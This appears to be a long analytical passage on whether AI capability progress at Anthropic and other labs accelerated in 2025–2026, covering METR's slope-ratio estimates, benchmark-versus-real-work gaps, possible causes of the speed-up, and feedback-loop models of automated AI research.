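The slope ratio could not include Opus 4.7 because the model did not set a record. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 (late May 2026) says that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos either. At the old pace, the Opus models would have needed almost four months after Opus 4.7 to catch up with Mythos. Until then, a method that uses only records ignores the models most likely to show that the old pace has continued. A better test would include every main release and give the larger models their own level.

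### Anthropic's caveats

Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made Mythos look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score imprecise. Few benchmarks and models linked the internal results to the public ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that its trend line had few points, but thought the earlier trend was steady enough that a real departure would be visible.

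The company checked that the ratio stayed fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. Refitting this way is a good safeguard against hindsight, and outsiders could do the same with other indexes.

The error bars on the chart are probably too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. Each sample contains most of the full set, so the results vary less than they would if each refit used a new set of benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives error bars about half as wide as the usual ones.

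Anthropic's conclusion was cautious. It said that its trajectory had bent upwards but that it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

### METR's estimate with unreleased models

METR had more data when it examined the question that autumn. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa says they also had the date each model became available to most employees. Using these dates puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones and removes the delay between finishing a model and announcing it.

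In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR's alternative assumptions about difficulty gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. They therefore cannot be dismissed as extreme cases.

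METR also gave an overall judgement, based partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team, but not all, thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani (2026) opened their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This leaves out METR's range, and METR's baseline was a 19-month period, not a year earlier.

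The baseline matters because the slope ratio divides by it. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow period before late 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 per cent faster than the baseline METR used, a ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

METR's ratio for all developers is 1.4, lower than its ratio for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Another possible explanation is that other companies had already sped up during the baseline period, which would lower the ratio for all developers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that OpenAI's pace on the public ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. The frontier as a whole has therefore not doubled its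 pace twice.

### A jump plus a smaller change of slope

Mowshowitz doubted that Mythos was a one-off jump with no change in pace. He considered that a valid reading of the public models alone, but he thinks the internal models rule it out. The estimated ratio has also risen as new models were added, from about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model to 1.9 in METR's report.

A pure jump should have had the opposite effect. If the only change had been a gain of 5.8 points in April 2026, a line fitted from October 2025 to October 2026 would have risen about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the old one, depending on whether the two lines had to meet. By October 2027 the ratio would fall to about 1.3, because more of the data would reflect the old pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 is above that range, but the lower end of its interval is not. The ratio alone is only moderate evidence against a pure jump,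 and the scores of the later internal models matter more.

These scores could also reflect a one-off jump combined with a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The figure is 1.69 if the faster pace starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. dprkay suspects that a doubling of the pace is recent and that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

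The older data give this reading some support. The table compares Anthropic's April figures with those expected if the pace had risen from 13.6 to 25.8 points a year on 1 October 2025, with no jump.

| Model | Expected points above the old trend | Observed points above the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 | about 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
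| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

Mythos was about where a faster pace would have put it, but neither Opus model was. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the gain of about 8 points between it and Mythos on Anthropic's chart, which is the gain expected if Opus 4.6 was on the trend. This comparison is a little unfair to METR's reading, because Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to fit the old trend. If those models were already ahead, they would have pulled the line up towards them. METR also used later scores and internal dates. nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's break in late 2025 even in the public index, which is evidence against the jump, though the data are sparse and noisy.

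Progress in the Opus models sped up later. By dprkay's estimate, they have since gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two trends can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic now trains them partly on the outputs of Mythos models, a technique called distillation. If so, an analyst who looked only at Opus would mistake a delayed one-off jump for a lasting speed-up.

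### Which data would decide

Waiting for new models is a slow way to distinguish METR's reading from dprkay's. With an old pace of 13.6 points a year, ratios of 1.9 and 1.63 imply new paces that differ by less than 4 points a year. In the earlier example, a year of new models still leaves a margin of error of more than 4 points.

Scores from October 2025 to April 2026 would be more useful, because the readings differ most over that period. Anthropic presumably had several unreleased models or intermediate versions then. METR could score them all on one edition of the AECI, date them by internal availability, and fit the full regression with separate levels for Opus and Mythos. If the winter models were already well above the old trend, the pace changed first, but if they were on it, most of the early gain was a jump. METR could publish the estimates of *c* and *d* even if Anthropic did not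 let it publish the scores.

For many safety plans, the difference between the two readings is fairly small. A dangerous level 50 points away would arrive in about 1.9 years at METR's pace and 2.3 years at dprkay's, compared with 3.7 years at the old pace. Telling either reading apart from a pure jump is far more important.

A faster pace that lasts only a year also looks like a jump when viewed over a longer period, because the trend returns to its old slope at a higher level. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. If it does, the whole period may later be seen as one large, drawn-out jump.

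### Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so jumps on different scales can be counted in the same unit. Mythos was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, so its jump was 5.8 / 13.6, or 0.43 years. The jump in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was about nine months.

In this unit, the same gain counts for less when progress is already fast. At the pace reasoning models later reached on the ECI, a jump like the one in September 2024 would be worth only four months. With a six-month threshold, jumps could seem to become rarer simply because ordinary progress has sped up. A safety team may do better to set the threshold in points, or in the number of months it needs to respond.

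AI Impacts applied its measure to past technological trends, from building heights to the speed of transatlantic messages. It found ten events that each produced a robust jump worth more than a century of earlier progress in at least one trend. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which increased the explosive power of bombs per unit of weight thousands of times over. Another was a new class of superconductors in the 1980s that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. AI Impacts also found 53 events with smaller or less robust jumps.

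About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large, robust jumps. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the investigators looked for trends that people had described as discontinuous. Even in this selection, the average trend had only about one such jump per thousand years. The survey shows that very large jumps happen but are rare. It provides little evidence about jumps worth five or nine months of progress, which are far below its ten-year threshold, and most historical records are too coarse to reveal jumps that small.

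### A jump that did not arrive

A fair count also has to include the times when people expected a jump and none came. In early 2025 some researchers thought developers might get a very large gain by scaling up reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the arguments for this reasonably compelling. The gain could have shown up as a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. That August he wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. GPT-5, released the same month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

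This counts against the idea that each large increase in an input brings a jump, but it is weak evidence about how often jumps happen. If jumps came at random, once every two years on average, an eight-month period would contain none about 72 per cent of the time. Anyone who concluded in August that jumps were over would have had to reconsider when Mythos arrived eight months later.

### Two jumps in four years

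A generous count gives two jumps in the four years to December 2026 (the reasoning models of September 2024 and Mythos), an average of one every two years. To see how uncertain this average is, we can assume that jumps occur independently and at a constant rate, so that the Poisson formula from the model of quarterly testing applies. Let *μ* be the expected number of jumps in four years.

The 95 per cent interval for *μ* runs from 0.242 to 7.22 and contains the values that make the observed count of two jumps reasonably likely. If *μ* were lower, the chance of two or more jumps would be less than 2.5 per cent, and if it were higher, the chance of two or fewer would be less than 2.5 per cent. Dividing by four years gives a rate between 0.06 and 1.8 jumps a year, or between one every 17 years and one every seven months.

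The number of jumps is also open to dispute. If a jump must be worth at least six months of progress, Mythos doesn't count. Someone who looks at individual companies might count another jump that never appeared at the frontier.

| Jumps counted in four years | 95% interval for the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 to 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.06 to 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.15 to 2.2 |

Adding companies to the sample helps less than it seems. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's break in 2025 was the same change OpenAI went through in 2024, the two breaks are one event. The two jumps in the main count also come from different indexes, one public and one internal, and an analyst who searches several indexes will find more jumps than one who follows a single index.

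These data can't support the claim that jumps recur at regular intervals. Two jumps have only one gap between them, here 19 months, and it takes at least two gaps to see whether they are similar. More time will help only slowly. If jumps kept coming once every two years, there would be ten after 20 years, and the confidence interval for their rate would still run from 0.24 to 0.92 jumps a year.

At the two ends of the interval for the jump rate, given two jumps, the chance of at least one jump in the next 12 months is 6 per cent or 84 per cent. A Bayesian calculation that starts from a standard neutral assumption about the rate gives 43 per cent. This estimate is only as reliable as that assumption, but it is high enough that a safety team would find it hard to defend a plan for next year that fails whenever a jump of five months or more occurs.

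## Comparing benchmark trends with performance in real work

Capability indexes and time horizons measure how well AI systems do on tests, mostly ones with answers that a computer can check. Safety models usually concern other abilities, such as running a research project. If performance in real work rises more slowly than test scores, people who base their plans on the scores will expect the danger too early.

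There are good reasons to expect a gap between benchmark results and performance in real work. Newsroom America points out that developers find reinforcement learning harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the answer takes a long time to arrive, as it does for someone deciding what to research next. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original time horizon paper's main authors argues that developers can train on anything a computer can grade, so a test will tend to overestimate real-world performance unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

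### METR's tests of judgement

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. How bad this result is depends on how many human designs the same researchers would have found useful, since researchers discard many of their own ideas too.

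In the second task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is, so this result depends more on whose judgement counts as correct than a coding score does.

Models are improving at evaluation design. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably clear METR's bar without being good enough to use, so a count of useful designs would have stayed at zero and missed the improvement. But the ratings have no unit, so we can't use them to tell whether judgement improved faster or slower than coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

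### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's own researchers give them. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

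OpenAI published a second report with the same main title on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

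Fitting METR's logistic curve to these four percentages gives rough time horizons, if each band is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 50 per cent horizon grew faster because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80 per cent figures are especially uncertain because they lie far below the shortest band in the table.

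Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are being automated while humans remain involved, but finds no significant end-to-end acceleration. Going by the ratios in a critique of METR's chart, Google's internal time horizon at 80 per cent success is about 9 minutes and OpenAI's is about 12.

### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark trends badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons at 80 per cent success and compared them with the companies' internal figures. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. With the horizons from the original AI 2027 scenario, those factors rise to 111 and 114.

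He also estimates a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios are about four times as large as the ratios of 33 and 41 because they compare the companies' internal results with a more capable model. The smaller ratios are fairer, but they also compare very different measurements.

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal figures |
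|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained tasks that METR selected | Tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| Human time | Mostly measured, using people new to the task | Estimated |
| Judge of success | Mostly a computer check | An AI classifier |
| Left out | Tasks with known flaws | Tasks with an uncertain outcome |

The choice of tasks alone could produce this 33-fold gap. According to METR's January note, time horizons for maths are fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR may therefore have measured its own tasks correctly, but the gap shows that its horizon needs adjusting before anyone applies it to work inside OpenAI.

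Results also depend on how success is defined. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to METR's reliance on automatic scoring, which can pass work that nobody would use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it was, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. By contrast, OpenAI's November figures leave out successes that involved any human help. Including them would have at least doubled the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the months that the September report covers.

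The human times may also differ, because METR's testers are new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who knows the codebase, and newcomers take three times as long, the gap shrinks from 33-fold to 11-fold.

Naam discusses three objections to his comparison: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap. If 15 per cent of researchers' requests at every task length are impossible, because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the feasible requests to succeed on 80 per cent of them all. On a curve like the one that gave a 64-minute horizon in the explanation of METR's method, this cuts the 80 per cent horizon by a factor of five, but the 50 per cent horizon by a factor of only 1.5. If 20 per cent of requests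 were impossible, no agent could have an 80 per cent horizon.

METR's own 80 per cent horizons are weak evidence as well. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all the results, so better performance on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 per cent horizon. According to the January note, a more flexible curve would be better, but METR had not fitted one, partly because the 80 per cent horizon was "kind of an afterthought".

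The ratio also overstates the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, a range that includes both internal horizons. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a benchmark-based horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, improving from 12 to 30 minutes would take little extra ability, and most of the real gap would be the 13-fold difference between 30 minutes and 6.6 hours.

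### A gap in level and a gap in growth

A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons only delays when agents reach a given horizon in real work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every 3.6 months, as on METR's latest tests, the delay is 18 months. If horizons in real work double only every 7.2 months, agents will need three years to reach today's benchmark horizon in real work. By then, the gap will have grown to about 1,100-fold if the benchmark trend continues.

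Many of the problems with METR's scale affect the length of the time horizons much more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler found this when checking the human times, and Transformer observes that METR's horizons grow at similar rates at 80 and 50 per cent success. The January note also treats the long-run slope as far more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. But these arguments all concern METR's tasks, and real work could still follow a slower trend, just as WeirdML showed none of the acceleration that Epoch AI found on other measures.

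Naam claims that there is also a gap in growth, with OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon growing much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks or AI 2027 would predict. The percentages for March and October also suggest slower growth at 80 per cent success. The result is much less clear at 50 per cent, because the doubling time of roughly five months is not far from METR's 3.6 months and four percentages are too few to tell them apart.

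The slow growth of the 80 per cent horizon is still surprising, because small gains in ability should lengthen horizons quickly in the range where METR's tasks barely get harder. Impossible requests could help explain it. As agents improve, they stop gaining on short tasks once only the impossible ones are left, but keep gaining on long ones, so the fitted curve flattens. OpenAI could test this by publishing how often agents fail at requests that would take a person five minutes. If many fail because information is missing, the 80 per cent horizon is a poor guide to progress.

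Changes in what researchers ask agents to do can distort the growth rate in either direction. OpenAI's September report says researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each band have also become harder, the success rates understate progress. But researchers may also have learned which requests agents can't handle and stopped making them, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

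Using a fixed task avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study that randomly assigned participants Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure. Repeating the study on messier work with each new generation of models would give a growth rate that doesn't depend on estimates of human time.

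### More code than software

When AI does more of the tasks in a job, the final output may not rise as much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used a matched event study, which compares developers who start using an AI tool with similar developers who don't, before and after the change. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, and the cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones.

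The gains were much smaller later in the production process. According to MIT Sloan's summary, projects increased by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. At 1, a given percentage increase in AI's contribution would always raise output by the same percentage, while at 0 the scarcer of the two would set the limit. A standard formula shows what 0.25 means if both contributions matter equally:

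output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the work done by AI and *H* is the work done by people, both starting at 1. If *A* rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. The formula is only an illustration, but its result is close to the measured increase in releases.

The study has some weaknesses as a check on capability trends. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start an ambitious project, and matching can't fully rule this out. A release can be anything from a small fix to a new product, so the number of releases doesn't measure their value. The paper dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models. Still, someone who judged AI's effect on software by the amount of code would have overestimated it several times over.

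### Which safety models need real-world evidence

A model of cyberattacks can rely more on checkable tasks than most safety models can, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again. An agent that succeeds in only 13 per cent of independent attempts has a 75 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. An 80 per cent time horizon would therefore understate this danger. Real networks differ from test environments, however, because failed attempts may alert the defenders.

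Forecasts of automated AI research need evidence from real work, including work that requires judgement. Agents write much of the code at OpenAI, but the company reported in September that high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of their output. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at 80 per cent success, because the intern works under human direction and may fail more than 20 per cent of the time. A forecast that treats such an intern as an independent researcher will predict automation too early.

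The assumed growth rate can matter even more than the level. According to METR's January note, changing the parameter in the AI Futures Model that controls how quickly time-horizon doublings get shorter can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Benchmarks provide little data on that parameter, and OpenAI's few months of internal results provide even less.

Testing Google DeepMind's continuity assumption also requires evidence about bottlenecks, because smooth progress on tasks can still cause a jump in output. In the formula above, raising AI's contribution from 2.8 to 10 while people's stays at 1 increases output only from 1.24 to 1.26. If AI then takes over the human part and does it equally fast, output rises to 10. A safety team that watched only software releases or research output would have little warning of this jump, so it should also test AI on the parts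 of the work that people still do, as METR does with evaluation design.

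## Finding the cause of a measured acceleration

If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a safety team still needs to know why, because the cause affects how long the faster pace will last. Suppose a dangerous level is 50 points away on the AECI. At least three cases fit the data so far. If a new training method caused the speed-up and its easy gains run out after another year, progress returns to the old 13.6 points a year and models reach the level 2.8 years from now. If the faster pace continues, they reach it in 1.9 years. If AI systems take over more of the research and the pace doubles again after a year, they reach it in 1.5 years.

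The cause also affects which precautions work. Kaplan's proposed pause before a company uses a new model in its own research would slow progress only if such models are speeding up that research. If the main cause is a larger supply of chips for experiments, limiting those chips would slow progress more.

### METR's attribution

According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 100 to 190, AI would account for 72 of the extra 90, and the pace without AI would be 118. On these numbers, progress at Anthropic is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI.

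The public reasons for the 80 per cent are thin. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also found that AI can't yet do much on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers saw early hints that this might soon change. The claim is therefore mainly about people getting more done with AI's help. Ruling out training compute strengthens the case for AI only if few other causes remain, and several do. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a factor unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

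Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's researchers are also very uncertain. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

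The result went against METR's expectations, which counts in METR's favour. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's staff seem to have changed their minds because of what they saw at Anthropic.

METR does not think AI was the main cause from the start. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If so, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other factors faded, because Anthropic's public scores have followed a roughly straight line since the pace changed. That would be a small coincidence, but it is only a mild objection because the scores are noisy enough to hide a good deal of variation.

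### Compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains the models, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more of it. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

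Suppose AI doubles the work that researchers get done, and Anthropic also doubles their compute. The extra labour alone would make progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. The extra compute would multiply that by 2^0.45, or 1.37, making progress twice as fast overall. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up and compute for 45 per cent. METR's 80 per cent share for AI then falls to 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 per cent.

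The calculation assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute this much, which outsiders can't check. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, the company would have added fewer, and AI would account for more of the acceleration.

The two percentages also measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, and METR's figure could be correct. Tadepalli's split is more useful for forecasting, because a company can copy an AI researcher far more cheaply than it can double its stock of chips.

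### One doubling at each company

nostalgebraist explains the speed-up without AI researchers, starting from the two separate doublings on the public ECI, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. The acceleration of the frontier in 2024 was really OpenAI's, because OpenAI then led for long enough that its trend and the frontier's were nearly the same. Anthropic had been slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so it was slightly faster again after its own and caught up.

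Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the change at Anthropic, which looks so similar, should have a different cause. Both changes could come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later.

The timing is a problem for this view because Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It had the same pretraining loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 but scored 10.5 points higher on the AECI, so the gain came from training after pretraining. That gain over eight months works out to about 16 points a year, which is not much above the old pace. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic must have greatly expanded its reinforcement learning later in 2025. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, since Anthropic could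 have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total grew as before.

The similar size of the two changes is also weak evidence of a common cause, because with few models and noisy scores, slope ratios of 1.5 and 2.5 can both look like a doubling.

### Other companies with similar tools

If AI assistance can double the pace of research, it should do so at other companies whose researchers have comparable models. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

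A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two accounts can both be true if AI's help mostly offset a slowdown from other causes, or if it became important only after the October report. The October account deserves more weight for now because it rests on a measured index, while the interview gives no figure to check. But one above-trend model is too little evidence to tell whether compute, organisation or AI's help caused the acceleration.

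OpenAI's data are harder to interpret. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that they count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and each contributor changed about eight times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a large effect at one company should be visible at the other.

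If chips were the bottleneck, we would expect the number of experiments to stay flat, so a flat number would support Tadepalli's point that AI labour needs compute to be useful. Researchers with better tools may also run the same number of experiments but choose them more carefully, which would not show up in this count.

### What to look for in 2027

The explanations differ in what they predict for the coming year.

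| Main cause | Expected pace in 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Anthropic's pace holds or rises, and companies with similar models speed up too | The pace falls back while researchers use AI more than ever |
| More compute for experiments | The pace follows the growth of research compute | The pace holds after research compute stops growing as fast |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Anthropic's pace falls once this training can't take a larger share of compute | A second doubling at OpenAI or Anthropic |
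| Compute and organisation behind one model, as at Google | Google's next models return to its old trend | Several Google models in a row stay above the trend without a comparable increase in compute |

If the reinforcement learning explanation is right, the pace may soon fall. *METR Time Horizons* expected the fall in 2026 or 2027, and dprkay thinks the share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again. With a new model every two months and the noise in the earlier example, a return to Anthropic's old pace would be detectable after about six months, and a second doubling of the pace after about four.

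A company may increase AI's help and research compute at the same time, so separating their effects requires data on inputs as well as scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The compute figures would test Tadepalli's explanation directly if they also covered the months before October 2025. The share of research that AI performs is less informative, because AI can do most of a task without a measurable speed-up, as happened with Google's production code.

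Experiments with people avoid some of these difficulties. In METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, random assignment made the two groups comparable, so hiring or reorganisation could not explain the difference between them. A larger trial could also vary how much compute participants receive. If the newer model helped much more when people had twice the compute, compute would be a bottleneck. Such a trial would measure how much AI speeds up a given piece of research, but not whether that research makes the next model better.

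### Davidson's feedback loop

Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages, each of which can weaken it. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model.

In a made-up example, each 10-point gain in capability quadruples research labour while compute stays fixed. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, research effort then rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14. Suppose ideas also become harder to find, so that each gain takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Each gain then takes 1.5 / 2.14, or 0.70, times as long as the one before. If the first gain took six months, the second would take 4.2, and if the pattern continued, any number of gains would take less than 20 months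 in total. The table shows what happens when one stage is weaker.

| Case | Research effort after a 10-point gain | Work needed for the next 10 points | Months for four successive gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages strong | × 2.14 | × 1.5 | 6.0, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1 |
| Scarce compute (exponent 0.25) | × 1.41 | × 1.5 | 6.0, 6.4, 6.8, 7.2 |
| Ideas get harder quickly | × 2.14 | × 2.5 | 6.0, 7.0, 8.2, 9.5 |

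AI quadruples research labour at every step in all three cases, but progress speeds up in only one. Evidence that AI already helps researchers a great deal is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, which depends on whether effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next gain.

Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case that better models supply more labour. They also persuade him that labour adds more to research effort than some economists believed. He believes only labour accelerated at Anthropic, so he takes its speed-up as evidence against the strict bottleneck view that faster growth in labour achieves little unless compute also grows faster. But METR's public finding covers only training compute. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, the speed-up is far weaker evidence that extra labour can accelerate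 research without faster growth in compute.

For the last stage, Davidson argues that doubting AI's role doesn't make the loop safe. If AI did not supply the extra effort, then the same effort must have produced more progress than before, which means that research yields more than people thought. This is right about the past year, but a discovery such as reinforcement learning for reasoning may raise the yield once and then leave researchers with harder problems. In the example, one easy gain would shorten one step, and the later steps could still get longer.

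Some algorithms also help only when training runs are large, which could weaken the loop if compute stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that compared old and new algorithms only at the larger size would credit the whole factor of 4 to research, though much of it came from having more compute. Davidson expects this error to be small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute changes little in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

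Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not make progress keep accelerating. He is more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, and he expects progress to become two to three times faster when that happens, even if progress does not accelerate further.

### Cotra's verdict and extrapolation

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence. She interprets the public report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

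The verdict depends partly on how much the trend has accelerated. METR's measured ratio is just below 2, and its uncertainty interval includes much lower values. Anthropic's policy compares the new pace with the fastest sustained past pace, which may have been higher than METR's 19-month average.

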